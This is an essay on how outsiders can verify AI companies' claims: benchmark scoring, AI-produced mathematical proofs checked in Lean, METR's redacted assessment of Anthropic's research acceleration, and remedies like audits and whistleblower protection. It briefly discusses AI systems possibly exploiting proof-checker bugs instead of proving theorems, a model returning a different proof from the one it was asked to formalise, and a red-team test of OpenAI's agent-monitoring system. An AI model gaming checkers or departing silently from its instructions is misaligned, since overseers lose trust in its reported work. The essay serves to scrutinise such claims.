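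Their scoring rule also helped raise the score. If a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. A system that solves each game half the time would average 50% with one attempt per game, but 75% if it got a second attempt after every failure. A measurement specialist would therefore ask how many attempts a score includes and how much each one cost.

Leaked answers are another concern because the 95.35% score is for the benchmark's public games, which anyone can study. Designers can tune a setup to those games, and solutions may end up in training data. ARC Prize scored Astra on a semi-private set. Before the new setup, Sol had scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. Leaks could explain that gap, but the public games could also be slightly easier.

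Zeng and colleagues explain that the score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time. A model scores 100% if it matches or beats this human baseline on every level. People who had practised would presumably need fewer actions. ARC Prize also states that humans can solve all of the games, but this does not necessarily mean that any one person solved them all.

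### Does the test measure what its name says?

Someone could answer all of these questions and still not know what a score means. Testing specialists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues examined it by having 29 expert reviewers read the papers behind 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

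About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. Without an estimate of uncertainty, a reader cannot tell whether a gap like the nine points between Fable and Astra would appear again in a new set of games. Bean and colleagues also warned about tests that mix two skills. If a logic puzzle requires an answer in a complicated format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong will look bad at logic.

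The review shows that weak validity is common, but a particular benchmark may still be useful. ARC-AGI-3 has better definitions than many benchmarks. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and presents its benchmarks as a way to measure how far current systems fall short. But abstract grid games cover only a small part of "any skill". A perfect score shows that a system no longer falls short on games of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence that the system could learn a skill such as running a restaurant.

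People who used GPT-6.2 Astra noticed a weakness that the games don't test. Mowshowitz found mostly negative reactions to the model, and described it as very intelligent but poor at working out what its user wanted. This informal collection of opinions can't show how often Astra misread a request, but it suggests a skill that a new test should cover, and daily users were well placed to spot it.

### Mathematical claims that people can check

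Mathematical discoveries are usually easier to check than test scores, though some are far easier than others. The July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was among the easiest. Levent Alpöge worked for the company whose model had found it, but that no longer mattered once other people had done the algebra.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematics was sound, but GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers other people had written. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the website that lists the problems, had missed those papers, and "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a published solution. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted the post.

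The searches were useful, since the solutions were scattered through an old and difficult literature. But checking Weil's claim that the problems were "unsolved" required knowledge of how the list worked, not expertise in AI. Bloom had that knowledge, and even a prize-winning AI researcher could not have helped without it.

The same kind of mistake is possible even when a computer has verified the proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a group of Erdős problems for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs in January 2026. Another AI system put the proofs into a form that a proof assistant could check. One of the problems turned out to have appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

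A result from May 2026 needed much more work to check. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the maximum would be at most n^(1 + ε), with ε shrinking towards zero as n grows. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements for which ε stays above some fixed positive number, however large n becomes.

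Nobody could confirm this by drawing the points and counting. If ε were 0.01, for example, n^(1 + ε) would be only about 15% larger than n for a million points. The proof relies on algebraic number theory, although the question is about geometry. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof and wrote an explanation of it.

AI reports and open letters carry more than nine names, but these nine people had to work through one specific argument, and any of them could have found a fatal mistake. Their agreement is strong evidence by Goldman's test. Their standing still mattered to readers who didn't know number theory, because those readers had to trust that the nine were able to judge the proof and had read it carefully.

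### What does a proof assistant check?

A proof assistant reduces the need for that kind of trust. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of a conjecture about stacking spheres, describes a formal proof as one checked down to the basic rules of logic in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, someone writes the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks whether every step follows from the rules and rejects any proof with a gap, regardless of who wrote it.

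Until recently, few people had the time to do this. Hales's sphere project took about 20 years of human work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) cites a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours. Cook assumed that a research page would take 20 times as long, so a 166-page paper would need 166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify a proof of that length in Lean.

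Speed brings a new problem, because people now receive more formal code than they can read. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the claim made in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
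3. Does the code prove that particular statement?
4. Could the proof depend on a bug in Lean?

Buzzard illustrated the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

Someone would notice that error as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If someone typed "n = 3" instead of "n ≥ 3", Lean would accept a correct proof of a case that mathematicians settled centuries ago, and someone could still announce it in a press release as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

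Checking that a formal statement matches a claim can require reading much more than one line. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. Lean's main library, Mathlib, which human experts review, does not yet contain the concepts this statement needs. A mathematician who knows both the geometry and Lean would have to check those lines, because an AI researcher without that background could not, even if they had built the system that wrote the code.

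OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume the code proves the conjecture.

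Human or AI readers still have to check manuscripts that have no Lean code. The authors withdrew three of these manuscripts within days because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Liu reports that an AI reviewing system he helped build found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. A mistake in a written proof may take a minute to fix or may invalidate the theorem, and it usually takes a specialist to tell which.

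### The Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematicians wanted to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly reaches infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can. About 10,000 AI agents had produced it in 88 hours, at a cost the company put in the millions of dollars.

OpenAI first described its Navier-Stokes result to reporters on a call. Alina Maria Stan pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) that outsiders had nothing to check yet. For a few hours, the main evidence was the company's reputation. By the next morning, OpenAI had released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines, which anyone with a suitable computer could check. The result is now established, and readers don't need to trust OpenAI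 to believe it.

The Lean proof could not settle who deserved the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem and had just posted a proof that the related Euler equations can blow up. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied it. "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," he said, according to Howlett in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

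Some facts support each side. Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem in a completely different way. But the model's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and by Bubeck's own account the model developed it over the weekend, after the date when Buckmaster believed the news had reached OpenAI. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed the approach, which weakens the similarity as evidence of copying, since both teams could have built on that earlier work.

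A specialist in fluid equations can judge how similar the two proofs are. Explaining the similarity would require OpenAI's records of what its staff knew, what they typed and what the model had learned in training. Even those records might not be enough. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used an OpenAI model in their work, and the columnist Zeynep Tufekci, quoted in The Week's *Proof* (2026), asked whether the company would "even be able to tell" if its system had drawn on that work. Employees of two rival companies were on opposite sides, so both accounts came from people with a stake in the dispute.

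Specialists also disagreed with the headlines about how much the theorem matters. OpenAI proved that blow-up can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that this establishes statements (C) and (D) in the Clay Mathematics Institute's description of the problem. Clay's rules accept a proof of any of its four statements, so the result answers the prize question. But Liu writes that mathematicians expected the version with a force to be much easier and find it less interesting. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blow-up without a force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean code. They had not yet released the proof's numerical part, which outsiders would need to repeat the whole check.

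### A correct theorem and a different argument

An AI system had translated OpenAI's 166-page written proof into Lean. In October, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof did not follow the written one. They accepted that the theorem was correct but took no position on whether the written argument was.

In one small example, GPT-6 Astra was given a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and this product equals −1.) It was asked for a Lean version of that proof. Astra instead returned a correct proof using the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, which was different from the one supplied.

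They found milder differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. In one step, the written paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs m + 5. In a second step, the two versions reach different bounds by different routes. Astra pointed out each discrepancy in about three minutes when asked, but confirming them by hand was slow and delicate.

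The first difference doesn't undermine the theorem. The functions involved have as many derivatives as needed, and the Lean proof works with the weaker bound. The written bound may well be right. It depends on adding up terms that shrink like 1/r³ over the points of a flat grid, where r is the distance from the centre. The number of grid points at about distance r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. But the Lean proof doesn't verify the written bound, so a mathematician who wants to use it in another paper has to check it this way.

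Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could resolve every possible ambiguity when translating mathematical writing into formal code. Because this result covers all conceivable texts, it is little guide to how hard any single paper is to translate. More usefully, they conclude that OpenAI's written proof needs the same review by human experts as any other, even though the theorem itself does not need that review.

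### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Andreas Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code and a short note.

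He published no ordinary paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Someone who read ten pages a day would need almost 70 years to finish. Yet a day later, the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib announced in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in it. They had worked through Buzzard's four questions:

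| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the hypothesis? | Used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
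| Could it depend on a bug? | Ran the exported proof through several checkers, some by outside contributors and in different programming languages |

By 2026, AI systems had become very good at finding bugs in software, including the kernels of Lean and other proof assistants. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI do this without being asked to. He still built a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction as long as standard set theory is consistent.

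Even that checker could fail if the software used to build it had a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, as Lean's creator explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' tools. Experts whose errors are independent are preferable for the same reason, but independence is easier to arrange with software. Ten number theorists may all have learned from the same textbook, but programmers can deliberately build a checker that shares as little as possible with the others.

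Alpöge's reputation as a serious number theorist gave people reason to take his note more seriously than the usual claim. After the checks, his reputation added nothing. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis. The draft had no formal version, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Vakil's standing helped the draft find readers but could not make up for those problems.

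An author's reputation stops mattering only when the whole proof is public, other people can repeat the check, and someone competent has confirmed what the formal statement means. Anthropic's and OpenAI's December claims to have found cryptographic weaknesses don't meet the first condition, because both companies are withholding their methods. Reputation also affects which claims people check. An unknown author with 17 million lines of code might have had to wait longer for dozens of volunteers with powerful computers to check it.

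### Novelty, importance and the AI's share of the work

A formal proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. In August 2026, OpenAI released Astra's results on ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. Liu notes that researchers in the field then raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. Judging this requires knowing which ideas were circulating in seminars and private drafts, and only a few people in each specialty know that. Even they may not know about work in a neighbouring field, so a specialist who recognises an idea provides stronger evidence about whether it is new than one who doesn't.

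Judging a result's importance also requires knowing what the field cares about. The Jacobian counterexample works in three dimensions, and therefore in every higher one, but most experts were mainly interested in two, where the question is still open. Many mathematicians were impressed by the method behind the unit distance result as well as the answer, and thought the result deserved publication in a leading journal. Specialists may overrate their own subject, so a reader can learn more by asking what other results a theorem makes possible than by asking whether it is a breakthrough.

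The AI's share of the work is often the hardest part to establish. "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" and "a number theorist proved it with the help of AI" are both fair descriptions of the same 17 million lines of code. According to a Quanta Magazine update summarised by Torres, Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, while most of OpenAI's results from October came from a single prompt. Checking the proofs in Lean would not reveal this difference. The evidence of the AI's contribution is in the prompts, drafts and failed attempts, which the person or company involved may not publish.

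As with ARC-AGI-3, the tools around a model can determine whether it succeeds. Liu describes a problem in algebraic geometry that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve, even with an expert's guidance. The same model found a new proof in 20 hours, without human help, inside Pharos, a system that organises many AI agents into something like a research group. Liu helped to develop Pharos, so he has an interest in the comparison, and one success doesn't show how often the system helps. But the claim that "Astra can prove research theorems", like its 100% score, is incomplete without a description of the setup.

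Estimating how well an AI system would do on a new problem requires counting its failures as well as its successes. OpenAI's system attempted about 4,000 problems to produce the 722 manuscripts, which Liu groups into 372 families of results. If each family counts as one solved problem, the system succeeded about 9% of the time, before subtracting any proofs that turn out to be wrong. A number theorist can explain how important one of those theorems is, but the estimate also requires someone who can judge whether the 4,000 problems were typical of open problems or chosen because they looked easy.

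## Who can vouch for what an AI company says about its own models?

Only OpenAI's staff know how the company chose those 4,000 problems. Outsiders are in the same position with many claims about frontier models, because the people with the best evidence are paid by the company making the claim and often own shares in it. Some of that evidence concerns models that nobody outside the company has used. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. CSET judged the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient to measure how far AI has automated AI research.

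### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Customers and investors pay for capable products, which gives a company a reason to exaggerate, while regulators and courts can give it a reason to understate. In January 2021, Elon Musk told investors he was highly confident that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a person that year. Two months later, Tesla staff told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the software was only a driver-assistance system. According to an official's note of the call, a tweet by Musk "does not match engineering reality". The regulator got the more accurate account, but calling the software driver assistance also spared Tesla the permits and reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars, so Tesla had a reason to say it whether or not it was true.

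Frontier AI companies also have motives both to overstate and to understate what their models can do. While OpenAI was selling GPT-5, Kevin Weil's post about the ten Erdős problems presented a good literature search as a set of discoveries. But if crossing a threshold in a company's own safety rules brings extra safeguards or a delayed release, the company has a reason to report a figure just below it.

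One statement can serve both motives. When OpenAI declared that Astra had Critical cyber capability, it accepted restrictions on the product and told customers how powerful the product was. Readers therefore can't correct for self-interest by discounting every company claim.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Doubling is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which Cotra (2026) summarised in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI automating that research.

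The evaluator METR read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording hid how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold, though it was not exactly false.

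METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the report's early warning threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could also have requested an outside review of the report, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not.

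In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff on the project between 12 August and 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. According to Brinsa, the team neither asked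 for nor received access to unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them) |
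| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The much wider range in the third row comes from choices such as how to model task difficulty, and METR thought most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A reader who saw only "1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8" would be too confident in the figure.

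METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

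Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That conclusion depends on the baseline as well as the factor of 2, because a faster baseline would make the ratio smaller. Anthropic's policy refers to its fastest sustained progress before AI helped much, but METR acknowledged that its own baseline period may have been unusually slow.

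Anthropic had already told investors, in a filing before its public share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have influenced the revision, though Anthropic's own forecasts could also have changed.

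### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't check whether METR overlooked one.

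METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers, because a second team might have reached a different conclusion. Competent evaluators would probably have agreed if the evidence had pointed clearly one way.

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more generally that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish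 reasoned conclusions.

There are still reasons to give METR's verdict considerable weight. METR had disagreed with Anthropic publicly, so its agreement was not automatic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff had also not expected substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. However, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the METR team had also received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it, and a colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed the work.

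### Figures that outsiders can analyse themselves

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI took a different approach in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, publishing its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces of text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

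METR used the published figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown. For example, suppose each tenfold increase in computing power removes 20% of the loss that training can still remove. That loss would fall from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and then 0.51, with each improvement smaller than the last.

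Anyone who doubts METR's calculation can repeat it with other dates or another curve, which nobody outside the company can do with Anthropic's redacted evidence. But outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI chose which models to include and measured loss on its own code, which outsiders don't have. The factor of seven describes one measurement at one company, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's research is seven times faster or that OpenAI is accelerating more than Anthropic.

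Even one published number can be useful. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that the code is no worse and no wordier than it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling, but they can say which assumption they reject, and anyone who measures how wordy AI-written code is can improve the estimate.

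### What did Britain's confirmation establish?

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed much less about the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December, keeping the algorithms and methods secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that the US government had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat.

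This is good evidence that the weaknesses exist. The agency belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service, which employs expert cryptographers, and it doesn't sell AI models. It would also lose credibility if the discovery turned out to be a mistake. The companies' actions also support the claim. Both moved up their switch to newer cryptographic standards to the first half of 2027, which will take time and money.

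The confirmation leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the AI models involved. A valid attack might weaken a cipher slightly or make it useless. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. That rules out one of the worst possibilities, but readers still can't tell from it what the attacks can do. The agency did not establish how much of the work the models did without human help, how many attempts failed or what the successful ones cost.

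Outsiders also cannot tell how independent the British opinion is. The agency's agreement adds a lot if its cryptographers worked through the full method and could have found an error, but much less if the Americans told them mainly the conclusion. And intelligence agencies have their own interests in cryptography. In 2013, leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the US National Security Agency had put a back door in a random number generator it had promoted as a standard.

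Someone can sometimes prove that a secret method works without revealing it. In 1535 the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia won a contest by solving 30 cubic equations set by a rival, without disclosing his method. Independent cryptographers could similarly set the companies new problems, such as forging a signature for a new key, if the weakness allows it. The test would reveal which algorithm is weak, so for now the companies might accept it only in private. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of their full write-up, so that when they eventually released the document, anyone could confirm that it hadn't changed since the fingerprint was published.

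### OpenAI's three dismissed researchers

Employees can contradict their company's claims, but doing so is risky. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

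Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to inform an evaluator. To judge, an outsider would need to know what the three researchers shared, whether OpenAI had approved the channel, and whether it had tolerated similar messages from other staff. The technical qualifications of the researchers and of OpenAI's managers do not settle these questions.

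The dispute matters for outside evaluation even if OpenAI's account is right. METR relied on interviews to interpret data at Anthropic, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. Their silence also becomes weaker evidence that the company's claims are true. If ten employees know a claim is false and each independently has a 20% chance of saying so, the chance that all ten stay quiet is about 11%. If fear reduces each person's chance of speaking to 5%, the chance that all ten stay quiet rises to about 60%.

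OpenAI has not shut evaluators out completely. METR's *Updates* page lists a report from 22 October in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. But they tested the system as it stood by 21 July, so the test provides little evidence of how freely staff have talked to evaluators since the dismissals.

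### What would each remedy let an outsider know?

Proposals for making company claims more trustworthy differ in what they would reveal:

| Remedy | What an outsider would learn | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | The verdict of someone who has seen the evidence | The evidence |
| Reporting standards for tests | How the company produced each published score | Tests that it never published |
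| Audits | Whether the company followed a stated rule | Whether the rule was any good |
| Whistleblower protection | That an insider disputes a claim | Problems that no insider notices or reports |
| Legal duties to disclose | Whatever the law requires, even if the company objects | Whatever the law leaves out |

Anthropic has gone further than other AI companies in embedding outside evaluators. In October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, as well as company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

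Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

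METR does not depend on Anthropic for money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it needs companies to give it access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and free use of models.

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that this kind of dependence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely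 report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. A comparable scheme for AI would have a public body choose the evaluator and guarantee its access.

Reporting standards would let outsiders check a score's setup, attempts and uncertainty, but a company could still publish only its best results. Medicine has had the same problem. In a 2008 study, Erick Turner and colleagues examined how journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones looked positive. The researchers could discover this because companies had to register their trials before they knew the results. An AI company could announce which tests it will run on a model, then report all of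 them.

Audits need an accepted standard, and the largest risks don't have one yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, so companies should publish the evidence and let researchers debate it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also found a lack of stable scientific consensus. Auditors can still check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or counted its computing power correctly.

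Whistleblower laws help most when they protect reports to the people employees need to talk to. A California law passed in 2025, SB 53, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who wants to correct an evaluator's misunderstanding would need the company's permission.

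Legal duties are the only one of these remedies that doesn't require the company's cooperation. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full METR report. Companies can also be sued for false statements in share filings, which makes those filings more credible than a blog post. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to prefer vague wording such as "may imminently meet", which is hard to prove wrong.

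Cost is a weak objection to the kind of review METR carried out. The review took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person, not counting the time of Anthropic's staff. Smaller developers would find such reviews harder to afford, which is a reason to require them only for the most capable models.

A more serious objection is that each additional organisation holding a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models, and that in May attackers had tried to reach its internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but described both incidents as near misses.

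Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals is also plausible, but the company decides for itself when that worry justifies a redaction. Anthropic could let a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, read the same evidence and write a separate conclusion before seeing METR's. It could also agree to publish the redacted passages after a year or two, when they would be less useful to competitors. Readers could then see how well METR had interpreted them and better judge how far to trust its next report.

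## Whose estimates of catastrophic AI risk deserve weight?

No group has shown that it estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe well. Even someone who had read everything AI companies redact would have to guess. Specialists in AI risk usually give much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and the evidence so far does little to show who is closer to the truth.

No AI catastrophe has happened, and one that ended humanity could happen only once, so the risk can't be calculated from past frequency. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about which estimate is right, even when the estimates are far apart. Suppose someone thinks a 20% and a 0.12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 are equally likely to be the right estimate, with the risk spread evenly over the years from 2023. After ten years without a catastrophe, that person should be only about 51% confident in the lower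 estimate.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described forecasting tournaments, Philip Tetlock's own method, as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent collapse). Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and it is hard to find nearer events that serve as proxies for the long-run outcome.

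An estimate of catastrophe also combines facts about AI with assumptions about institutions. For a catastrophe caused by misuse, it is roughly the product of three probabilities:

P(AI gains the ability) × P(someone tries to use it, given the ability) × P(defences fail, given an attempt)

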